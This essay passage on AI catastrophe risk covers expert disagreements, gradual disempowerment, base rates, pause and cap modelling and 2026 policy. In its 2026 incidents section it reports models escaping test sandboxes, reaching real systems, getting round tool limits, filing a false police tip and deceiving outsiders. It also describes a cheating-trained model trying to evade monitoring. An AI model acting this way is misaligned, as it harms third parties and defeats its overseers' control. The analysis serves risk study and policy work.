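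The AI researcher Yann LeCun takes the opposite view. He expects AI to improve gradually and people to develop countermeasures as it does. For example, he expects everyone to have an AI assistant that works like a spam filter against manipulation by hostile AI systems. He also expects breakthroughs to spread so quickly that nobody keeps a decisive lead. Koçak and colleagues found that LeCun and Yampolskiy agree about the current state of AI and both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether people can recover from its failures.

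Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are at least as pessimistic as Yampolskiy. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that any developer using anything like present methods would lose control of a superintelligence. An online supplement to the book, *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, compares superintelligence with nuclear weapons. A country that builds a bomb owns it, and its scientists don't have to worry that the bomb will become smarter than they are and decide to escape their control. Engineers can also calculate roughly how powerful a bomb will be before they build it.

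They see two possible advantages for AI. The first is that designers could in principle choose how an AI system thinks, whereas nobody can choose the physics of a reactor. In their view, though, nobody is close to understanding AI well enough to do this. The second is that AI could help with alignment research. They doubt this would achieve much, because people have no good way to check the answers, so the AI would have to be very capable and already aligned.

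Yudkowsky and Soares say humanity has only one shot at superintelligence. Developers can test weaker systems as often as they like, but the first test of a system able to overpower everyone is also the first time that a failure would be fatal. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that organisations give a system more responsibility only after it has done well in less important work. For example, a robot that stole paperclips when told to fetch them quickly would soon be withdrawn for repair. This safeguard fails if a system can behave well while it is weak and badly once it is strong. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem and note that developers can examine a system's internal workings, but it is unknown how well that will work on systems cleverer than the examiners.

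### Losing control without an accident

People could also lose control gradually, which Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues call *gradual disempowerment* in a 2025 paper of that name. They start from the premise that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do the work and fight the wars, leaders will have less reason to care what most people want.

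People could gradually lose control to AI without anyone making a reckless decision. A company might replace its managers with AI because its competitors have done so, and a ministry might let software write its rules because the software makes fewer mistakes. Each change can make the next one easier. For example, companies that profit from automation can spend some of the money lobbying against limits on it. Eventually people might be unable to take back control even if nearly all of them wanted to. If the loss of control were permanent, it could count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody had died in an accident.

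Oil is a partial precedent. Governments that rely on oil revenue need less tax from their citizens and tend to be less democratic, though researchers dispute how much of this is due to oil. Norway already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil, and it kept them.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" catastrophes, such as a sudden takeover by AI, from "accumulative" ones that build up from smaller harms. Narayanan and Kapoor take slow harms such as growing inequality and the concentration of power seriously, but think they are unlikely to be existential. They may be right, since people have reversed some bad trends before. But most methods of managing hazards would miss an accumulative catastrophe. Investigators would have no single accident to examine, and a safety record could look excellent while people were losing the power to act on it.

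### Comparing AI with older technologies

If AI resembles nuclear power or aviation, their accident rates are some guide to its future. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any past events are similar enough to give a probability of an AI catastrophe. Comparing AI with these older technologies can still suggest whether their accident rates are likely to understate or overstate the risk from AI.

| Feature | Older technologies | Advanced AI | The older base rates are probably |
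|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Nine nuclear-armed countries | A few leading developers, with more likely to follow | Too hopeful |
| Scarce materials | Plutonium or enriched uranium | Large numbers of advanced chips for training, far fewer to run a finished model | About right at first, then too hopeful |
| Speed of change | Designs stay in service for decades | Developers replace models within months | Too hopeful |
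| Survivable failures | Many in aviation, few in reactors | Many so far, possibly none with superintelligence | Too gloomy now, too hopeful later |
| Ease of copying | Every bomb or aircraft needs its own materials | Copies cost almost nothing | Too hopeful |
| Learning and resisting | None | Possible, and more likely as systems improve | Too hopeful |

The *number of actors* matters because, as Sotos argued, each one adds to the total risk. If five developers could build a dangerous system today and that number doubled every two years, there would be 160 in ten years. Each would have to be 32 times safer to keep the total risk the same. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the knowledge is already widespread and that better methods and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost.

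AI is most like nuclear weapons in its need for *scarce materials*. The largest training runs need huge data centres, which are expensive and easy to see. But a thousand bombs need roughly a thousand times as much bomb material as one, while a model has to be trained only once, however many copies are run. Chips are therefore a bottleneck mainly before a dangerous model exists.

The speed at which AI models change weakens any safety record, because the rule of three works only if the thing being tested stays the same. A year of safe operation by one model is weaker evidence about its successor than a year of safe flying is about the same aircraft's flights the next year. Speed also has a benefit, since a developer can replace a faulty model on its own servers in a day, whereas an airline may need years to change a part on every aircraft.

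*Survivable failures* currently make AI easier to manage. Developers can learn from frequent small failures, as airlines do, so today's systems may improve faster than the record of nuclear reactors suggests, since reactors have had only a handful of meltdowns to learn from. But aviation's record would be too optimistic a guide if an AI failure could kill everyone.

Copying an AI system also copies its flaws, so one flaw can appear in every copy at once. Yudkowsky and Soares note that someone who makes one nuclear weapon in a laboratory can't deploy 100,000 copies a week later. Identical systems are also poor backups for each other because they can fail together, as the diesel generators at Fukushima did. Using models from many developers would reduce this risk, but more developers could then make a fatal mistake, so people can't fully avoid both risks.

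*Learning and resisting* separates AI most clearly from everything else in the table. Water behind a dike doesn't try to get out. The closest precedents are human opponents, such as spies and thieves. The accident records of airlines and reactors leave out deliberate attacks, so they greatly understate the risk from a system that works against its guards. A system with good aims could instead help the guards find faults.

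The most important feature is that AI might work against the people who control it. If it never does, most of the other features are familiar problems in a more difficult form. If it does, and it is more capable than those people, past accident rates hardly matter.

### The incidents of 2026

A series of incidents in 2026 gave the first substantial evidence of how well companies manage AI systems that act by themselves. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes four kinds of incident. Claude ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data it was not supposed to have, and got round limits on one of its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic found little real-world impact and notified each agency.

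A Claude model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), the police did not learn of the tip until Anthropic told them in October, 81 days later. The site had marked it as spam, so no detective saw it. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour described in its October report to "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop, and says it is changing Claude's training.

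Other incidents were more serious. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three in which Claude had reached the open internet and gained access to real companies' systems, the earliest in April (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth, from January, which the company found only in August because its first search had missed some of the records. In all four, a setting in an outside partner's test had left internet access open by mistake, and Claude had been told it was in a simulation.

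The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had a similar problem in tests where it deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude and two by an OpenAI model, and that some deceived people outside the test.

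As with reactors, the rate depends on what the analyst counts:

| What the analyst counts | Incidents | Runs or records | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| British tests with internet access | 9 | 43 | 1 in 5 |
| Anthropic's first review of tests that might have reached the internet | 3 | 141,006 | 1 in 47,000 |
| All the records in Anthropic's later, wider search | 4 | About 481 million | 1 in 120 million |

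The last rate is low mainly because most of those records came from work in which such an incident was unlikely. The first may overstate the risk in ordinary use, since the institute had switched off the safeguards that protect released models. Scale matters, as it did in Weinberg's calculation. At the middle rate, a company that ran a million such tests a year would have about 21 incidents.

Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident and about three to find the April one, and it looked for them only after another company had reported a problem. A dangerous system that could copy itself might do irreversible damage in much less than three months.

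The response was faster. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month after the company disclosed its first three incidents, says the company paused outside security tests of unreleased models and stopped its riskier training for several weeks. It built a monitor that blocks suspicious actions and alerts a person, moved high-risk tests into stricter isolation, and asked outside testers to adopt the same precautions. It then resumed the tests and most of the training. The British institute no longer allows internet access by default. These changes resemble aviation's cycle of investigation and repair, which is encouraging.

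The same account describes some familiar weaknesses. Anthropic had relied mostly on one layer of defence in these tests. It had begun a company-wide security drive in April and moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, but the drive overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. Rasmussen's reactor study similarly left out some of the worst dangers. Anthropic had also been creating training tasks faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to them for about a month, and it found faults in more than 10 per cent of the tasks. Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

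Outside checks were weaker than in aviation, where official investigators examine the wreck themselves. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they relied only on the company's own report and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. They expect different terms in future. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing so much. Outsiders can't tell whether companies that publish less have had fewer incidents or have looked less carefully.

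AI developers have one advantage over people who manage nuclear weapons because they can replay a near miss. Nobody can rerun the Cuban missile crisis with a different submarine captain. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that rewarded cheating, then tested it in simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. The model attacked simulated systems and tried to evade monitoring, while the company's released models didn't misbehave to the same degree. This is good evidence that faulty training can cause such behaviour, though Anthropic doesn't think it is the only cause.

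Replays can also measure progress. According to Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*, the rate of severely harmful actions in reconstructed scenarios fell from 82 per cent to between 31 and 33 per cent with newer models. Reaching one in a million would take another 14 reductions of the same proportion. The scenarios came from failures of older models, so they may miss weaknesses that only the newer ones have. A model might also behave better than usual if it recognised the replay as a test.

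## How long a pause or limit on AI could hold

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support international work on ways to slow AI development. Some campaigners want to go further and stop anyone from building superintelligence. Either policy would postpone the step risk of creating it. But somebody would have to enforce the policy every year, and enforcement would get harder as chips and training methods improved.

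A ban on dangerous AI training runs that worked in its first year might fail in its tenth if training keeps getting cheaper. Suppose a dangerous run costs $10 billion today, which only a few companies and governments can afford, and the cost falls by two thirds each year. After ten years the same run would cost about $170,000, which many thousands of organisations could afford. In Sotos's terms, the number of actors able to cause a catastrophe would keep growing.

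### How a pause changes the risk

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan models a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can do all software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The main inputs come from *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that writes detailed scenarios of AI development. The project's researchers assumed, as an example, that takeoff at full speed would last 18 months and carry a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. They stressed that they were highly uncertain about both the speed and the danger.

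The hazard rate at any moment in Gan's model is

(state hazard + step hazard × speed) × e^(−S)

Speed is how fast AI capability is advancing. S measures what safety researchers have learned, and adding about 0.69 to it halves both kinds of hazard. During a pause, speed is zero, so only the state hazard remains, and it shrinks as S grows. When development resumes, the laboratory builds the same series of models with more safety knowledge.

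At full speed the cumulative risk, H, is 1.39, which gives the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Suppose the laboratory pauses for a year at the start of takeoff while its safety researchers carry on as usual. Using the first model for another year adds only 0.018 to H, because that model is relatively weak. The year's research cuts the later risk to 36 per cent of its original level, or 0.49. H falls to 0.51 and the chance of catastrophe to 40 per cent.

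That 40 per cent is an input to the model. The AI Futures Project had guessed that strict regulation could reduce the risk to about that level, and Gan set the productivity of safety research to match.

In the model, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months of takeoff, when AI is most capable. If the laboratory keeps its usual safety spending and waits until after about month 16 to pause, the pause makes a catastrophe more likely, because the AI in use is already dangerous by then and little later danger is left to reduce.

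### Learning first

Under Gan's safest policy, the laboratory devotes all its computing power to safety research for the first year. That power quadruples during the year, so the laboratory can then follow its original 18-month path with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use the rest for safety research. Customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received over five years. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 8 per cent.

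The 8 per cent risk applies if safety research is 69 per cent as productive as in the main scenario. If it were equally productive, the risk would be 2 per cent. Its true productivity is unknown and could be much lower than 69 per cent.

Gan calculates how productive safety research must be for regulators to promise both to keep the whole industry's hazard below about 4.9 per cent a month and to delay AI by no more than a year. Without safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 57 times that ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. Even with every computer working on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work would take about 17 of the 30 months regulators have. If research were less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, it would take more than 30 months, and regulators would have to exceed either the hazard ceiling or the one-year delay.

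How far a pause reduces the risk also depends heavily on whether lessons from weak models still apply to strong ones. A one-year pause that moves research computers into safety work lowers the risk to 15 per cent if all the lessons carry over, but only to about 31 per cent if half of them lose their value during takeoff.

### If the danger does not end with takeoff

All these figures include danger only until the end of takeoff. Gan assumes, as in the AI Futures Project's example, that AI still under human control could then help make its successors safe. On this hopeful view, people take the step to superintelligence only once.

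Gan's settings also show how much this assumption matters. At the end of the learn-first policy, the hazard reaches the ceiling of 4.9 per cent a month, and half of it comes from using the final model. If development stopped there and nobody learned anything more, that half would remain, and at 2.5 per cent a month it would give a 26 per cent chance of catastrophe in the following year alone.

If safety research continued at its ordinary pace, the hazard would fall by about 6 per cent a month. The chance of catastrophe would then be 34 per cent in the months after takeoff, and 39 per cent including takeoff itself. If research were as productive as in Gan's main scenario, those figures would be only about 3 per cent and 8 per cent. So the same policy could leave humanity fairly safe or in serious danger, depending on how productive safety research is.

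### A cap of 1 per cent a month

The AI Futures Project suggests four ways for the American government to slow its own AI companies. It could pause all improvement of the most advanced models. It could require companies to devote minimum shares of their computing power to serving customers (perhaps 70 per cent) and to published safety research (perhaps 25 per cent). It could bar them from using models less than nine months old for AI research. Or it could cap the existential risk that each company may cause, as estimated by outside assessors with the same access as employees.

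The group thinks the cap would be the best option if it worked well, because companies would benefit from anything that made their systems safer, including methods that don't slow them down. Its example limits risk to 1 per cent per company per month. The table shows how much risk companies would cause if they used their full allowance.

| Period | One company | Three companies |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 1% | 3% |
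| One year | 11% | 30% |
| 18 months | 17% | 42% |
| Ten years | 70% | 97% |

If three companies each operated at the cap of 1 per cent a month for 18 months, the total risk would be about the 40 per cent that the group thought regulation could achieve. That might be an improvement on 75 per cent, but the rule could work only for a short time. For a 90 per cent chance of surviving a century, each of the three companies would have to keep its risk below about 1 in 34,000 a month, a limit roughly 340 times stricter. The AI Futures Project itself calls 1 per cent enormously high. By comparison, American aviation rules allow no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

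The assessors could not confirm their estimates in time by waiting to see whether a catastrophe occurred. By the rule of three, showing that each company's monthly risk was below 1 per cent would take about 300 company-months without a catastrophe, or more than eight years for three companies. The assessors would therefore have to rely on judgement while companies pressed them for lower estimates. A government could also use the same system to punish a company it disliked.

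### Why a pause between rivals gets harder to keep

Competition with China would also limit how long an American pause could last. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, imagines a leading country six months ahead of a follower that makes about four fifths of its initial progress by copying. If the leader stops, the follower gradually runs out of things to copy and has to rely on its own slower research. The follower catches up twelve months after the leader stops, so the leader can safely pause alone for at most about a year.

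If both countries pause, the gap between their best AI systems stays the same, but in the model their computing power keeps doubling every six months. A secret project that started late in the pause would therefore have more computing power than one that started early, and would take less time to overtake the leader. The other country would have less time to discover the project and restart its own.

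Gan then asks how long the agreement would be worth keeping. Each country gets 2.5 points if both keep the pause and 1 point if they race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2 points, and one caught in time gets 1 because the race resumes. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability p, cheating earns an average of 3.2 × (1 − p) + 1 × p points. That is less than the 2.5 points for keeping the pause when p is above about 32 per cent.

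Inspectors need to reach this 32 per cent in less and less time, so monitoring becomes more expensive. The table shows what the pause is worth to each country after it has paid for enough monitoring.

| Months into the pause | Months a secret project needs to catch up | Value of the pause after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
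| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

After 18.9 months the value falls below 1, and the countries would rather race than continue the pause. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would hold through at least month 31.8. The calculation doesn't apply after that, because the model assumes a 36-month pause and the planned restart would come before a country that cheated could catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would never agree to pause.

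If the betrayed country needed a month to restart its programme, cooperation would last only 14.8 months. If both sides promised to do the same amount of safety research, with inspections to check it, cooperation would extend to 25.5 months because the pause itself would be safer.

The dates are much less reliable than the mechanism. Gan invented the monitoring cost and had no evidence for the national values behind the points. The standard of deterrence is also low, because a country that cheated would still have a 68 per cent chance of success. When Gan uses risks from the takeoff scenario instead of milder ones, the agreement works only from month 6.1 to 10.4. Before that, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let a cheat win than restart, and the follower would know it.

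### The five-year pause in Plan A

The most detailed plan for a longer pause is *Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The group's *AI 2040* describes the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. Under the plan, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and let AI advance under shared limits. They pause AI development in 2035, when AI is about as capable as top human experts, and begin building superintelligence in 2040. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030.

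People would still use AI during these years. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy in the scenario roughly doubles every year, and only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. Large numbers of expert-level AI systems, locked in guarded data centres, work on alignment. If they don't solve it, the pause can continue.

Five years is more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in Gan's example, but the two are hard to compare. The countries in Gan's example pause near the start of takeoff, while those in Plan A pause near the end. Plan A also slows the growth in computing power to between about 25 and 100 per cent a year from 2034. Gan's agreement fails after computing power has grown about ninefold, which would take 3 to 9.5 years at Plan A's rates. On this rough comparison, a five-year pause could hold, but that is far from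 assured.

Inspectors would also have to find the chips. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the writer Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, reports the group's estimate that inspectors could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. A secret project using the remaining 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to become dangerous. Gan's formulas suggest that this delay depends on keeping new chips away from the project. Starting from the beginning of takeoff, the project would take about 21 years if its chip supply never grew, but four years if the supply doubled every six months.

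*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, from Forethought, a research group broadly sympathetic to the plan, warns that the pause could make a later race far more dangerous. On its reading, computing power would be about 100 times greater by 2033 than in 2030, and about 10,000 times greater by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes runaway AI progress about five times faster. Runaway progress that would have lasted a year in 2030 could then take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

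To make a pause or limit hold, Plan A proposes that the United States and China each be able to destroy the other's computers. American data centres would be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, and their chips would stop working unless the rival country kept sending them permission to run. If either country cheated, the other would cut off permission and destroy the data centres.

Forethought doubts that a government would carry out this threat. A government that discovered cheating would have to strike first, unlike one retaliating against a nuclear attack, and it would know it would lose its own data centres in return. To stop the cheat from rebuilding, it might also have to destroy chip factories and most of the AI-run economy. It would have to detect the cheating within hours, and a president who hesitated for a few days could act too late.

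Forethought leans towards limiting chips first and letting software improve slowly. Governments could allow more chips later, but they would find it very hard to destroy data centres their economies had come to depend on. The drawbacks are that new software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and that AI may be easier to understand when its abilities come from more computing power than from better software.

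Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that Plan A puts its own chance of happening at 5 to 20 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe at about 15 per cent even if it does happen.

### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed *mutual assured AI malfunction*, a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. They argue that any major power would sabotage a rival that was approaching superintelligence, because it would fear domination if the rival succeeded and a worldwide disaster if the rival lost control. It would first use spies and cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps bomb data centres. Since every government could expect this, none would try to race ahead.

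The idea doesn't require rivals to trust each other, so it might restrain them while they negotiate something better. But it works only if each side can tell how far the other has progressed. Satellite images can reveal a data centre but not a new training method that makes the same chips ten times more useful. Governments would also have to decide which projects were dangerous enough to attack. If they set the threshold too low, they would fight over harmless systems, and if they set it too high, they might attack only after the developer had copied the model elsewhere.

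The threat also creates a state risk. Suppose it led to a serious crisis between nuclear powers every five years, each with a 1 per cent chance of ending in nuclear war. That would add 0.2 percentage points to the annual risk of nuclear war, almost as much as the 0.25 per cent that experts estimated in 2024 for a nuclear catastrophe from any cause. Like nuclear deterrence, the arrangement would have to survive every crisis for as long as anyone could build superintelligence.

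### Prohibiting superintelligence until it is safe

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that people could build it safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supported building it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a similar policy might work. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, restrict dangerous research and check that members complied. People could keep using today's safe applications.

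*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a conditional treaty instead of a prohibition. Companies could keep developing AI until government safety institutes judged the risk unacceptable, and would then have to pause. If experts couldn't tell whether a new system carried a 0.1 or a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, a prohibition would keep it off the market, but the conditional treaty might let its developer proceed.

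A ban on superintelligence would lack several of the conditions that helped other bans succeed. Existing AI can partly substitute for superintelligence, and large data centres are easy to see. But researchers could develop better methods without large facilities, and the knowledge would survive a ban. A government that kept its chips could resume quickly, and if it built superintelligence it might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. In these respects a ban looks more like nuclear disarmament than like the phase-out of ozone-destroying gases.

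*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* says the plan rejects a complete and permanent pause partly because such a pause would probably fall apart within years or decades, perhaps when relations between the great powers are worse. An agreement with a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year would have a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten years but only a 28 per cent chance of lasting twenty-five. Alexander adds that if dangerous AI could eventually run on the sort of computers universities have, enforcing the ban might require authoritarian policing or a general slowdown in economic progress.

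Supporters of a long ban could also call for closing the factories that make advanced chips. That would slow the growth in computing power and make a collapse of the ban less sudden, but it would also make any hidden stock of chips more valuable. A ban that eventually failed could still be worthwhile if researchers used the time to make superintelligence safer. If they didn't, the ban would postpone the danger and possibly make the race that followed faster.

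### The cost of waiting

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers how long people alive today should want to wait for superintelligence. A safe superintelligence might cure ageing. If everyone then had the death rate of a healthy young adult, the average person could expect to live about 1,400 more years, compared with about 40 now. On those figures, people who cared only about their own expected lifespan should accept up to a 97 per cent risk of death, because a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years is worth about 40 years.

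Delay can still be worthwhile. About 0.75 per cent of the world's people die each year, so a year's delay helps the average person only if it raises the chance of success by at least that proportion. If the chance is 80 per cent, preparation during the year would have to raise it to about 80.6 per cent. Gan's first year of safety research raises the chance from 25 to 60 per cent, which is far more than enough. A decade's delay would not help the average person if researchers learned nothing during it.

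Bostrom sums up the best strategy in many of his models as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers would move quickly until they had very capable systems, then pause briefly before putting them fully to use, because the most capable systems should be the most useful to study. Gan finds some support for a later pause, but only under certain assumptions. If safety research became three times as productive during takeoff and half the early lessons lost their value, the best time for a one-year pause would be about month 9. Even then the risk would be 27 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for a pause at the start.

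Pausing late also relies on developers being willing to stop when they are closest to their goal. Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, partly because of the unused computing power that worries Forethought. People who give future generations equal weight could accept most of this analysis and still want to wait much longer.

### Policy at the end of 2026

By early December 2026, governments and companies had agreed to much less than any of these plans. On 29 September, six firms (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised safety controls and audits but accepted no penalties and no limit on speed.

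In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) explains why such an agreement may not slow AI companies down. Each company could win a large prize by finishing first, but bears only part of the danger that its haste creates. In the model, three competing companies complete takeoff in 18 months with a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. If one rule bound all three, they would take 69 months and the risk would be about 4 per cent. A company that slowed down alone would achieve much less, because its rivals would only partly follow.

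On 30 November OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities. As The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and could raise the limits over time. The suggested measure was *perplexity*, or how uncertain a model is when it predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is about as unsure as if it were choosing between ten equally likely words.

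Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to work with OpenAI. But he argued that perplexity leaves out much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily manipulate it. A limit on perplexity might also encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns tasks by trial and error. A system could then become much better at acting in the world without getting better at predicting text.

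Members of the US Congress had put forward three major AI proposals by 4 December, none of which had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, each would create a regulator able to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, comes closest to the pacing proposals because it would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months, which is as long as the whole takeoff period in the AI Futures Project's example.

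The kind of pause modelled by Gan would require the United States and China to let foreign inspectors count their chips and audit their data centres. Neither government had publicly offered to do so, though the two had begun to talk about AI. In September, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that Washington had announced regular discussions and a channel for dealing with AI incidents. After the presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump said they had agreed on the need for some joint guardrails but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The American treasury secretary said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such promise in the written statements.
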